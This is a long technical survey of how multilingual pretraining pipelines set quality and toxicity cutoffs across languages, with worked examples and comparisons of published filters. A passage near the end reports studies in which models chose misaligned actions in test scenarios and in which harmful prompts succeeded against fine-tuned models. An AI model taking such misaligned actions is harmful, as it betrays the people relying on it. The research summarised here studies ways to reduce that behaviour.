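The three shared classifiers perform too similarly to rank. All of them beat unfiltered text, but the margin shrinks from about 2.5 points in the smallest model to about half a point in the largest. The largest had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before it received the filtered text, so filtering had less room to change the result. Even a classifier trained only on English pages did much better than no filter at the smallest size and came close to the others. This again suggests that most of the ability to rank pages comes from the multilingual embeddings.

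The classifier's score levels carried over to new languages less well than its rankings did. Sabolčec and colleagues had a language model write encyclopedia-style articles in eight languages and compared their scores with those of ordinary web pages, using versions of the classifier trained on different numbers of languages. In languages missing from the training data, the articles still scored higher than the web pages, but scores were lower overall. The results improved with more training languages. Because the articles stayed the same throughout, worse writing in a language such as Basque can't be the only reason for the low scores. At least part of the gap is a score offset that depends on which languages the classifier was trained on.

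The training method probably explains some of this. The network is trained to minimise average absolute error, and when an embedding carries little information, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the score of a typical web page, which is low. A good page in an unfamiliar language then gets a score between the one it deserves and the typical one.

For languages beyond the top 100, Sabolčec and colleagues compared the classifier with three language models that rated pages for educational value. The correlations, which test only how the classifier ranks pages, were positive in all the languages tested except for one model's ratings in Asháninka, from Peru, and another's in Hote, from Papua New Guinea. The language models may themselves perform poorly in these two languages, so it's hard to say whether their ratings or the classifier's scores were wrong.

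Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% of text in each language, so the low scores for languages missing from the classifier's training data were harmless. A global cutoff would have removed the most text from those languages simply because they were missing. FineWeb2 has more than 1,700 language-script pairs outside the top 100.

### Three scorers that have to agree

Ali and colleagues based their method, JQL, on human ratings. Fifteen annotators, mostly with technical backgrounds, rated 511 English web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The pages came from FineWeb-Edu's annotated data, with 100 at each score from 0 to 4 and 11 at 5. Three annotators rated each page. At least two of them agreed on 78.5% of the pages, but on 14% the highest and lowest ratings differed by more than two points. In a pilot without a training session, some annotators had misunderstood the task despite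 written instructions.

Ali and colleagues machine-translated the pages into 35 mostly European languages and kept the ratings. They tested language models as judges on these translations and chose Gemma, Mistral and Llama, which then rated up to 500,000 web pages in each language. They trained small scorers on top of multilingual embeddings to predict each judge's ratings, using 500,000 pages spread evenly over the languages. The scorers' average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was between 0.72 and 0.74. It was clearly lower in Irish, Maltese and Basque, which the embedding model had probably seen little of.

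Letting the scorer read up to 8,192 tokens of a page instead of 512 raised the correlation by an average of about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and by up to 12 points in languages such as Irish and Maltese. Small languages may gain more because tokenizers often split their words into more pieces, so 512 tokens cover less of the page.

To pass the cutoff, a page must score above the 60th percentile with all three scorers, or above the 70th in the stricter version. Ali and colleagues compute the percentile separately for each scorer. Their description doesn't make clear whether they also compute it separately for each language, but they probably do, since each of their test models was trained on a single language.

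As with CulturaX's twelve measures, the total share kept depends on how much the scorers agree. At the 70th percentile, the filter would keep 30% of pages if all three always agreed and 2.7% if their scores were unrelated. The real figure should be much closer to 30%, because their pairwise correlations are above 0.87. But the scorers may well agree less in a language that the embedding model represents poorly, and the filter would then keep a smaller share of that language even with the same percentile cutoffs.

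To test the selections, Ali and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters in 13 of the 35 languages, on 14 or 27 billion tokens each, and compared them with models trained on text that had passed FineWeb2's rules. Both filters started from the same unfiltered pages. The changes are relative to FineWeb2:

| Percentile for each scorer | Tokens kept | Final benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
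| 60th | +4.8% | +4.6% |
| 70th | −15.8% | +7.2% |

The looser filter kept slightly more text than FineWeb2's rules and still produced better models. In Polish it kept 16% more. The exceptions were Lithuanian and Ukrainian, where the models did not clearly improve, although the filter kept up to 23% and 33% more text. Ali and colleagues also applied the stricter filter to Arabic, Chinese and Thai, which none of the scorers had been trained on, and the models improved in all three. That filter kept 2% more text than FineWeb2 in Arabic and 40% less in Thai. These percentages don't measure how strict the new filter is in each language, because the share of text that FineWeb2's rules remove also varies by language.

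Ali and colleagues conclude that percentiles work better than absolute cutoffs such as "at least 3". Their main evidence is that the judges use the scale differently. Gemma tends to rate pages about one point higher than people do, so a cutoff of 3 keeps more text with Gemma than with Llama or Mistral. Yet Gemma ranks pages as well as any of them, and Spanish models trained only on Gemma's selection did about as well as those trained only on Llama's.

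That is a good reason not to move a cutoff from one judge to another, but it doesn't rule out using one cutoff for many languages with the same judge. If Gemma rates pages one point too high in every language, developers can set its cutoff one point higher, at 4, for all of them. A global cutoff fails only when the error varies between languages, and the experiments with percentiles didn't measure that variation.

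### Training on pairs of translations

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, tried to build the common level into the classifier. They began with 300,000 pairs of English texts and combined the verdicts of four English quality raters on which text in each pair was better. The model learns a score s for each text, such that the probability of text A being better than text B is

P(A better than B) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

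where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues then translated the pairs into 17 languages and kept the English verdicts.

Comparisons within a language can't fix the level, because only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 0.5 to every Thai score leaves all the predictions for pairs of Thai texts unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore added 150,000 pairs in which the two texts are in different languages, and 75,000 pairs in which one text is a translation of the other. For the translations, the correct answer is a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the extra penalty is

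−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

which is smallest at d = 0. It comes to 1.39 when the scores are equal, 1.45 when they differ by 0.5 and 1.63 when they differ by 1. The penalty thus pushes hard against large offsets and only gently against small ones.

Chen and colleagues compared a rater trained with these extra pairs to one trained without them, using 10,000 documents with versions in several languages. The rater trained with the pairs gave more similar scores to versions of the same document. They measured the squared difference between the scores, so the comparison tests the level of the scores as well as their ranking.

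They also tested GPT-4o as a direct judge on texts translated into Arabic and Spanish, instructing it to ignore the language. When it graded each text from 1 to 10, the grades for the same content varied considerably between the two languages, mostly among texts with grades from 3 to 6. This variation is awkward for a global cutoff, which is likely to fall in the middle of the scale. When GPT-4o instead compared pairs of texts in the same language, its judgments in Arabic and Spanish were nearly the same.

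Although Chen and colleagues had worked to make scores comparable across languages, they kept the top 10% in each language to preserve the natural mix of text in the crawl. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on their selection averaged 51.0% across 18 languages, against 48.7% for a random selection with 50% more data. In the 13 languages that FineWeb2-HQ also covers, the averages were 51.8% with their selection and 49.0% with FineWeb2-HQ. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.2% with their selection and 56.2% with one from a rater trained on GPT-4o's multilingual comparisons. These are some of the larger gains from a shared classifier, but because each language had its own cutoff, they are evidence that the classifier ranks pages well within a language, not that its scores are comparable across languages.

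Chen and colleagues also found that rating English texts and translating them into other languages gave 51.0%, while translating multilingual texts into English and rating them there gave 50.0%. Sabolčec and colleagues chose to translate into English because this preserves the topics and quirks of each language's own web, and because their translation models worked better in that direction. Their choice also helps when setting a cutoff, though benchmarks may not show it. A rater trained on translations of English pages can learn to score them equally across languages and still underrate pages that people wrote in Thai, which differ from translations in subject and style.

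### Released corpora with one score for all languages

The EuroLLM project, which develops open models for European languages, comes closest to releasing a corpus with a shared quality score. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes absolute cutoffs for English. Pages had to score above 2 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, and the developers raised the cutoff to 3 for the later stages of training. For the other languages, they translated scored English texts and trained a classifier, EuroFilter, on the translations. Since each translation keeps the score of its original, this training also encourages comparable scores across languages, at least on translated text.

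*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) applies EuroFilter to all its non-English web text and divides the pages into three tiers, reserving the best for the last stages of training. The developers released the result as EuroWeb. The report doesn't give the score cutoffs between tiers or the share of each language in each tier, so readers can't tell whether the cutoffs are the same in every language or how much text each language would lose at a given score.

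*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, describes using one quality classifier for web text in both languages and selecting the top 10% of documents "across the entire dataset". This could mean a single ranking of English and French pages together, or a separate ranking for each language. A single ranking would make the cutoff global, with the same minimum score for both languages. The 10% would then apply to the combined total, so either language could lose far more than 90% of its pages.

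Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) provide a more detailed resource in *propella-1*. Their models rate pages on 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value and depth of reasoning, using the same definitions for 57 languages. They released ratings for more than three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages, from corpora such as FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0. Anyone can therefore apply one minimum rating to all 15 languages and count the documents that remain. The counts would show how much a global cutoff keeps in each language, but not whether the differences between languages reflect real differences in the documents.

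### The case for a common rubric score

The best argument for a global cutoff is that a rubric score is meant to describe the page itself. If the instructions define 3 out of 5 in words, a page that fits the description should get a 3 in any language, regardless of the quality of other pages in that language. The quality that "top 10%" represents depends on which other pages the crawler found.

Suppose a language has 1,000 pages, 100 of which score at least 3. A cutoff of 3 and a rule that keeps the top 10% both select those 100 pages. If a new crawl adds 1,000 pages of spam, the cutoff still keeps the same 100, but the percentage rule now keeps 200, including 100 unchanged pages that it rejected before. If a library instead puts 1,000 good books online, the percentage rule rejects most of them.

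A common rubric also lets developers explain why they rejected a page and lets speakers of the language dispute the decision. If a filter instead keeps the top 10% of 300 million pages, nobody can check whether a page belongs in that group by reading it.

A rubric can account for some differences between languages. In about 8,000 words of instructions, Idahl and colleagues told the rater to expect fewer words for the same content in languages such as Turkish and Finnish, and to consider formal levels of politeness in Japanese and Korean. But a rater can still apply the same instructions more strictly in one language than in another. Idahl and colleagues tested their models against ratings from Gemini-3-Pro, and the largest model reached an agreement of 0.78 out of 1. If Gemini-3-Pro were too strict in Finnish, a model that matched its ratings perfectly would be too strict as well.

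Developers who use a global cutoff of 3 need to check, in each language, whether the classifier's scores around 3 are too high or too low. Ali and colleagues' translated pages could provide a first version of this check, since they include about 100 pages at each score from 0 to 4 in every language. Ali and colleagues compared only the order of the pages' scores across languages, but developers could compare the average scores of the same pages.

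Developers who filter many languages with one small classifier would have to check that classifier as well as the language model that supplied its labels, because poor embeddings can compress a language's scores. Suppose the classifier correctly scores a typical page 1 but halves every other page's distance from 1. A page then needs a true rating of 5 to reach a cutoff of 3, so almost nothing in that language would pass.

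Speakers should also rate some original pages near the cutoff, because a matched set of translations isn't enough. Ali and colleagues' pilot suggests that these raters would need training first. The annotators sometimes disagreed by more than two points on the same English page, so a developer should compare averages over many pages and not expect a score of 3 to be a precise boundary for any single page.

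For a language with no reliable translation system and no available speakers, a global 3 is an untested guess about the scorer.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained language models on data selected by the same quality classifier under both a global cutoff and per-language cutoffs. Penedo and colleagues came closest by comparing unchanged English values with values adapted to each language, but for rules about features such as punctuation and repetition, not for a classifier. In their main comparisons, Sabolčec and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Turki and colleagues changed the classifier between models but kept a fixed percentage of each language's data.

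A global cutoff also changes how much text each language has left, which makes it harder to compare fairly with per-language cutoffs. If a model trained under a global cutoff did worse in Thai, the cause might be poorly chosen Thai pages or too few of them. To separate these causes, researchers could give every language the same number of training tokens under both rules and record how often each page repeats, then rerun the test with the mix of languages that each rule produces. They would also need several runs with newly trained classifiers. The test should include languages that were missing from the classifier's training data, because the two rules would probably differ most there.

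## Setting cutoffs for value and harm filters

Quality filters usually keep a small top share of each language's pages, often 10%, while harm filters remove the few pages with the highest scores and keep the rest. Whether a harm filter removes 1% or 5% of a language's pages hardly changes how much text is left or the balance between languages, so these two arguments for setting retention rates language by language are weaker for harm filters.

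An absolute standard is also easier to justify for harm filters than for value filters. A mediocre page may be worth keeping in a language with little text, because a model can still learn vocabulary and grammar from it. But a page that calls for violence against a minority is unacceptable even if other pages in its language are worse.

Suppose three languages have a million pages each, and that 1%, 5% and 12% of the pages are harmful. Even if a scorer ranks every page correctly, removing the top 5% in each language works well only in the second:

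| Share of pages that are harmful | Harmful pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Harmful pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 50,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

In the first language, four fifths of the removed pages are harmless. In the third, 7.4% of the remaining pages are harmful, far more than the first language's share before any filtering. If scores were comparable across languages, a single cutoff would remove only the harmful pages and all of them, which is 10,000 in the first language, 50,000 in the second and 120,000 in the third.

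Scores that are comparable across languages are hard to get, though, and offsets between languages matter most for a harm filter because its cutoff is in the tail of the score distribution. In the earlier example with normal curves, an offset of half a standard deviation tripled the share of pages removed.

### What existing pipelines do

The toxicity filter in *Apertus* removes the highest-scoring 5% of texts in English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese, using a separate classifier for each language. Most of the training labels come from ToxicCommons, a collection of old books and newspapers that a language model rated for five kinds of harm. *Apertus* counts a text as harmful if it scored above zero on any of the five. ToxicCommons has no Chinese collection, so for Chinese *Apertus* adds comments from a dataset about sexual toxicity. The Chinese score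 therefore probably measures something narrower than the German one.

The developers also balanced each training set so that half the texts were toxic, which changes what a score means. If s is the classifier's score and π is the real share of harmful pages, the probability p that a page is harmful follows from

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

as long as the pages otherwise resemble the training texts. A score of 0.9 then means a probability of about 16% if 2% of a language's pages are harmful, and 50% if 10% are. Between this and the different training texts, the nine scores have no common scale. That is a good reason to remove a fixed percentage in each language, despite the errors in the table above.

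The toxicity filter doesn't cover most of the corpus. Apertus includes 1,811 languages, and 1,802 of them have no toxicity filter, including at least 12 of the 20 that have a quality filter. An abusive page that would score in the top 5% for toxicity in Polish stays in the corpus if it is in Czech. Even in English, the developers didn't apply the filter to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu, because they regarded selection for educational value as restrictive enough. This treats a quality filter as a substitute for a value filter, which may be fair, but a clearly written, instructive page can still be hateful.

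Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, describe how they built ToxicCommons and trained a classifier on it, called Celadon. Celadon rates a text from 0 to 3 on each of the same five kinds of harm: violence and four kinds of bias. Arnett and colleagues then apply the same rules to the total in all nine of their languages, which include Latin but not Chinese:

- A total of up to 3, with no single rating of 3, needs no action.
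- A total of 4 to 6, or a single rating of 3 and nothing else, gets a content warning.
- For a total of 7 or more, a language model rewrites the text.

These cutoffs are global and much more lenient than the Apertus labels. A text with a total of 2 counts as harmful in the Apertus training data, while Arnett and colleagues keep it unchanged. The difference matters most for violence. In Celadon's training data, 36% of texts had a violence rating above zero, compared with 2% to 12% for the other four kinds of harm. Arnett and colleagues also found that the language models they tried as raters flagged almost any description of violent events. A filter trained to detect any rating above zero may well remove a lot of military history.

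Wrongly flagging a harmless text does less damage in Arnett and colleagues' method than in a deletion filter, because the text stays in the corpus with an unnecessary warning. But they have little evidence that a total toxicity score of 7 means the same in Polish as in English. People labelled only 15 passages, which the team used to choose and instruct the language model that labelled the other two million. The choice of model affected the scores, since Claude 3 Haiku tended to rate texts as more toxic than people did, and GPT-3.5 as less toxic. The Italian collections were rated among the most toxic, and 15 passages are too few to show whether the cause is the Italian texts or the rater.

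*Common Corpus* (2025), a large multilingual collection of openly usable text, used Celadon to filter out harmful content before release.

Idahl and colleagues also rate content safety on a five-level scale, which provides a common harm rating for 57 languages. They warn that their definitions may be biased, particularly for underrepresented languages and cultures, and that the safety ratings can't replace a dedicated moderation system. Some of the commercial models that supplied their training labels refused to rate problematic documents, so people had to label a small number by hand.

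They also argue for language-specific cutoffs, because properties such as commercial bias are distributed differently in the six FineWeb2 languages they compared. But they think these differences probably reflect what is on the web in each language. For harm, that would favor a common cutoff.

### The same text with different toxicity scores

The best-documented offset is in Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, from 0 to 1. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085. For Italian tweets and their translations, the median difference was close to zero.

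Even with a gap of only 0.085, a filter using the cutoff of 0.7 that Perspective's documentation recommends would remove roughly ten times as many tweets in German as in English. A developer who saw only the removal rates might mistake this for a real difference in how rude the tweets are.

Translation can't be the whole explanation, though it could have softened the insults. Nogara and colleagues got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into both German and English. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 clearly toxic English sentences into five languages and found higher average scores in German and Portuguese. In Portuguese, 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher than in English, which would happen less than 2% of the time if higher and lower scores were equally likely.

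Subtracting 0.085 from every German score would be a poor correction. The scores have odd spikes, with ten exact values accounting for more than a tenth of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap grows with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Part of that correlation is an artefact, because most of the English versions score close to zero, which makes the gap nearly equal to the German score. The tenfold gap at 0.7 is a direct comparison and doesn't depend on the correlation.

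A better correction is to find the German cutoff that removes the same share of the German tweets as a cutoff of 0.7 removes of their translations. The shares should be equal because the tweets and their translations have the same content, and so the same amount of harm. Equal shares are a poor target for the whole web in two languages, because one may contain more harm than the other.

In other languages a filter may miss harm instead. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, had five language models label Urdu posts and their English translations as hateful, offensive or normal. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts passed as normal in Urdu although the same model flagged the translation. These are shares of all posts, so the share of harmful posts that the models missed must be higher.

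The misses are only one kind of disagreement, so they don't show that the models are too lenient in Urdu overall. GPT-4o had the fewest misses, at 2.4%, but 16% to 18% of its labels changed between the two versions. In most of those cases, it therefore judged the post more harshly in Urdu or moved it between "hateful" and "offensive". If errors in both directions cancel out, the filter removes about the right number of posts, but many of them are the wrong ones, and no cutoff can fix that.

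The size of these differences also depends on the translator. On a subset of 125 posts, 12.0% of GPT-4o's labels changed when Google Translate produced the English version, and 24.8% changed when an open translation model did. So a developer who measures an offset with one translation system should repeat the measurement with another before moving a cutoff.

*ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested overestimate toxicity in French comments. Without the same test in English, we can't tell whether the models are too strict specifically in French or in general. These studies cover different scorers and kinds of text, so their results can't be used as per-language corrections for a new filter. They do show that the amount of text available in a language doesn't predict the direction of the error, since German has plenty of text.

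Another option is to translate pages before scoring them. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), translating text into English and using an English classifier beat classifying the original text in 13 of 16 languages, when the classifiers for the original text had no training data from the benchmark. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, which measures only ranking, like the Spearman correlations for quality classifiers. Scoring every page with one English classifier should also bring the scores closer to one scale, but translating a whole web corpus is expensive.

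Sabolčec and colleagues reduced that cost for quality scores by translating only a sample to train their classifier. The same method could presumably work for toxicity. But if abusive pages in unfamiliar languages scored too close to the typical page, as good pages did, a global harm cutoff would remove too few of them, whereas a global quality cutoff discards too many good pages.

### Filters meant to make models safer

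Some recent filters aim to change how a model behaves, and the evidence for them comes from English. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored English web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They scored each page with both a language model and a small classifier built on an English embedding model, then used the higher score to miss as little harmful content as possible.

Maini and colleagues found that a stricter harm cutoff does not always make a model safer. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered data and 43.8% for the model trained only on pages with a harm score of 0. They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding rewritten versions of the mildly harmful pages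 lowered the rate to 33.6%, and also adding examples of refusals and moral education lowered it to 20.0%.

As with Ali and colleagues' three scorers, the effect of taking the higher of two scores depends on how often the scorers agree. In a language they handle badly, they could agree less often, and the same cutoff would then remove more harmless text. This too is an inference, since Maini and colleagues worked with English data.

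*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) filters out discussion of AI, because a model that reads many stories about treacherous AI systems might learn to imitate them. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. In test scenarios with two options, a model with 6.9 billion parameters chose the misaligned action 45% of the time when trained without the filter and 31% when trained with it. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data lowered the rate to 9%. Tice and colleagues note as a limitation that they trained their models in English.

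To extend this filter to other languages, developers would need a separate list or classifier for each language, built to the same definition, and should expect it to remove very different shares of the text. In Thai, the English list would catch a few names, such as HAL 9000, but miss nearly all other discussion of AI. Removing 9.3% of the text in every language would be worse. In a language whose pages come mostly from Bible sites, a filter required to remove that share would end up deleting scripture. These English experiments can't show whether filtering or adding text in one language changes a model's behaviour in another.

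### Choosing a cutoff from the two kinds of error

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on machine translation for 1,600 languages, comes close to setting harm cutoffs by error rate. It tests whether translation systems add toxicity that wasn't in the original, using sentences that professionals wrote to be harmless. It first subtracts each language's average toxicity score on these sentences. Then, for each pair of languages, it sets the cutoff so that about 5% of the harmless translations exceed it. Pairs without such sentences share one global cutoff.

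Developers could use this method for a corpus filter, because harmless text is easy to find and they could translate one set into many languages. But a 5% false positive rate is far too high for a corpus. If 1% of pages are harmful and the filter removes all of them along with 5% of the harmless pages, 83% of the removed pages are harmless. Developers also can't use harmless sentences to measure how much harm a filter misses, and an offset measured on those sentences may not hold for abuse.

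*Omnilingual MT* also applies a global cutoff, requiring a raw toxicity probability above 0.20 so that small fluctuations at low scores don't trigger the filter. If a language's toxic sentences never score above 0.20, the filter can't flag any of them, wherever the first cutoff is set.

To measure both kinds of error, developers need harmful pages as well, and people who can recognise them. They would start by writing down what counts as harmful, with examples, before looking at any removal rates. Speakers of each language would then label random pages from several score bands, more of them near the planned cutoff. Here is an invented result for a language with a million pages:

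| Score band | Pages | Share that speakers call harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5,000 | 70% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10,000 | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20,000 | 15% |
| Below 0.6 | 960,000 | 0.5% |

About 19,800 pages are harmful, and each possible cutoff trades one error for the other:

| Cutoff | Harmless pages removed | Harmful pages missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 15,300 |
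| 0.8 | 2,000 | 11,800 |
| 0.7 | 8,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.6 | 25,000 | 4,800 |

As with quality filters, the best cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful page is twice as bad as removing a harmless one, the filter should remove pages with at least a one-in-three chance of being harmful, which puts the cutoff at a score of 0.7. In every other language, the cutoff should be the score at which speakers of that language judge a third of pages harmful.

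Finding the cutoff takes fewer labels than measuring the total harm missed. With 200 labels in the band from 0.7 to 0.8, the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to set the cutoff. In the lowest band, 200 labels would turn up about one harmful page, and the estimate of 4,800 harmful pages would have a standard error just as large. Even 2,000 labels would leave a standard error of about 1,500 pages. Developers with few annotators should therefore use most of their labels near the cutoff and report the total missed as a rough figure.

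Hateful text is also unpleasant to read. Arnett and colleagues say that using language models as labellers spares people from reading it and saves the cost of paying them. Labelling a few hundred pages per language is a much smaller burden on people than labelling a whole training set, and it checks the part that matters most.

### Why the error rates won't all match

A developer might prefer the filter to have the same error rates in every language. This requires matching two rates, the share of harmless pages removed and the share of harmful pages missed, but each language has only one cutoff to adjust.

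Suppose harmless pages score 0 on average in two languages, while harmful pages average 3 in the first language and 2 in the second, where the scorer is worse at telling harmful pages from harmless ones. The standard deviation is 1 for both kinds of page in both languages. A cutoff of 2.05 removes 2% of harmless pages in each language, but misses 17% of harmful pages in the first and 52% in the second. Lowering the second language's cutoff to 1.05 cuts its misses to 17%, but the filter then removes 15% of its harmless pages.

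The developer could still match both rates by making the filter worse in the first language, but that would help no one. With a cutoff of about 1.8 there, and a random 45% of flagged pages let through, the filter would remove 2% of harmless pages and miss 52% of harmful ones, as in the second language. The useful remedy is a better scorer for the second language. Until there is one, the developer has to decide which error to accept.

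Even if a filter has the same error rates in two languages, speakers would notice a difference in what it removes. Say it removes 2% of harmless pages and 80% of harmful ones in both. If harmful pages make up 1% of the web in the first language and 5% in the second, 71% of the pages removed in the first language are harmless, compared with 32% in the second. Someone who inspected the removed pages would think the filter much less fair in the first language.

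Setting cutoffs by the harm each error does applies the same standard to borderline pages in every language, but it doesn't equalise any of these error rates. It seems the best available choice when the purpose is to enforce one definition of harm. Developers should still publish the error rates, because the right cutoff doesn't really protect a language if the filter misses half the harmful pages in it.

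### Whose definition of harm?

All of this assumes that one definition of harm applies in every language, which many people would dispute. The labels behind current filters come from a narrow range of places. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that their texts are mostly in Western European languages, and most date from the 18th and 19th centuries. Idahl and colleagues say that their definitions reflect one team's choices. A single cutoff on such scores would apply that team's judgment of religious insult or sexual decency to everyone.

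Per-language cutoffs can't correct a scorer that ranks documents in the wrong order. Suppose a scorer rates a satire of a religion as more harmful than a sermon calling for the punishment of apostates, but speakers of the language consider the sermon more harmful. Any cutoff that removes the sermon will also remove the satire. If the definition of harm is wrong for a culture, developers have to change the labels, because changing the cutoff only changes how much the filter removes.

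*CultureGuard* (2025) does something like this for models that check prompts and answers for safety. It separates the culture-specific examples in an English safety dataset and adapts them before translating the data into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. A pretraining filter could use the same approach, but it might not benefit as much, since web pages differ a great deal from prompts.

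The objection is also much stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. Few people would defend different standards for incitement to murder in Dutch and in Thai, but more would defend them for blasphemy, swearing and sexual frankness. A total score like Celadon's adds religious bias and violence together, so developers have to choose one cutoff for both. With separate scores, they could apply the same standard to calls for violence in every language, and either let speakers of each language set the standard for more disputed categories or not filter those at all.

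Letting speakers of a language set the cutoff for a category is risky because the speakers who are easiest to recruit may share the majority's prejudices. If most of them consider any mention of homosexuality indecent, their cutoff will remove gay people's writing in that language. The labellers should therefore include members of the groups that the category is meant to protect, and developers should examine disagreements between labellers before averaging their labels.

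A language is also a poor stand-in for a culture. A typical pipeline sets one cutoff for Spanish, although it is spoken in many countries, and Urdu speakers in Pakistan, India and Britain may not agree about what is offensive. Where speakers disagree about a page, labeling it may be better than deleting it. Maini and colleagues mark risky passages with a special tag during training, and Arnett and colleagues add warnings in the language of the text. Both methods keep the page available to the model, so a mistaken cutoff does less damage, and a later developer can still apply a different standard.

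## Checking which languages and cultures remain

Developers can audit a filtered corpus by counting each language's documents and tokens before and after every filter, examining the sources, topics and genres left within the language, and testing how well a model trained on the corpus answers questions about the places where people speak it. A corpus can pass one of these checks and fail the next. For example, a filter could keep the planned tenth of Spanish documents but remove nearly everything from Bolivia.

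### Counting documents and tokens

The number of languages in a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage. Penedo and colleagues report that 642 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs have 100 documents or fewer, and only 203 have at least 10,000.

Document counts can also mislead. Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of French documents with each of six filters, and the results ranged from 43 billion to 132 billion tokens because some filters selected much longer documents than others. An audit therefore needs both document and token counts.

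It also needs them after every stage, to show where the text disappears. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, come close to this for a corpus of European Portuguese, which they built from the Portuguese Web Archive:

| After this stage | Documents | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw archive | 5,392 million | |
| Filtering by web address | 3,441 million | 64% |
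| Text extraction | 1,654 million | 48% |
| Language identification and rules | 731 million | 44% |
| Removing duplicates within each collection | 148 million | 20% |
| Quality classifier, then duplicates across collections | 24.6 million | 17% |

The last row combines two steps, so readers can't tell how much text the quality cutoff removed. These two steps kept 17% of the documents but 23% of the tokens.

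Simple counts can also reveal errors. FineWeb2 has 84,495 documents labelled Middle High German, a language that died out about 500 years ago. They average about 6,000 words, compared with about 530 for modern German, and take up more disk space than all of the dataset's Swahili text. It would be worth reading a few of them before training on them.

### Scripture and encyclopedias

To see what the small corpora contain, Penedo and colleagues looked at the websites their documents came from. Among the sites that recurred most across languages, they marked 39 as Bible-related and four as belonging to Wikipedia or its sister projects. These 43 sites supply more than half of the documents in 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs (about 70%). Most of those documents come from the Bible sites, and Wikipedia supplies only a small part of the text in most languages.

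The figure is approximate because it misses Bible sites that aren't on the list and counts every page on a listed site as Bible-related, whatever its topic. But it does show that a language label guarantees little about what the text covers. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from a translated Bible, but hardly anything about how the language's speakers farm, cook or argue about politics.

Penedo and colleagues give two causes, the lack of other text online and GlotLID's reliance on Bible text for training. They do not list cutoffs as a cause. An identifier trained on Bible text may fail to recognise a football report in the same language and give it another label or a low confidence score.

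The filters may have increased the Bible share. If the word list for a small language comes mostly from scripture, a short recipe is more likely to fail the filter than a psalm. The 70% figure is for the finished dataset, so it doesn't show how much the filters contributed. Penedo and colleagues also released the data from before the rules and word lists were applied, so anyone can check how much the Bible share changed. The filters did a lot of harm if it rose from 30% to 60%, for example, but little if it rose only from 60% to 62%.

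That comparison can't reveal what the identifier missed, because the earlier release already has language labels and confidence cutoffs. For that, developers need pages whose language they know from another source. Suppose speakers of some language list 200 pages that they would want in a corpus, such as local news, radio transcripts and forum threads, and the developers trace each one:

| What happened to the page | Pages |
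|---|---|
| The crawler never collected it | 110 |
| The identifier gave it another language | 50 |
| Its language confidence was below the cutoff | 10 |
| The rules or quality classifier removed it | 6 |
| It is in the corpus | 24 |

In this invented case, changing the cutoffs could recover at most 16 of the 176 missing pages. The developers would do better to crawl more sites and retrain the identifier.

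Larger languages need a content check too. Ali and colleagues scored the documents that FineWeb2's rules had kept and found that Lithuanian documents had a clearly higher average educational value than those in other languages. They attribute this to the rules, but the Lithuanian web may be more educational, or their scorer may give Lithuanian text higher scores than equally educational text in other languages. The scores of kept and removed documents also overlapped heavily, which is a good reason to read samples of both.

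### When a dialect scores lower

A per-language cutoff can correct for a scorer that underrates a whole language, but not for one that underrates the writing of a particular group within that language, because the same cutoff applies to all text in the language.

Suppose a language has a million documents, and 10% of them are in a dialect. The dialect documents are as good as the rest, but the classifier scores them half a standard deviation too low. Scores are normally distributed within each group, and the filter keeps the top-scoring 10% of the language's documents.

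The cutoff then falls at 1.245 standard deviations above the main variety's average. For a dialect page to reach it, its true quality has to be 1.745. The filter keeps 10.7% of the main variety and 4.0% of the dialect, or about 4,000 dialect pages instead of the 10,000 that correct scores would have kept. The table shows how this changes with the strictness of the filter:

| Share of the language kept | Main variety kept | Dialect kept | Dialect's share of the filtered corpus |
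|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.9% | 32.6% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.26% | 2.6% |

An audit by language would find no problem, since the filter keeps exactly the share of each language that the developers chose. A matched set wouldn't help either if all its translations are in the main variety. Loosening the filter reduces the loss but doesn't remove it.

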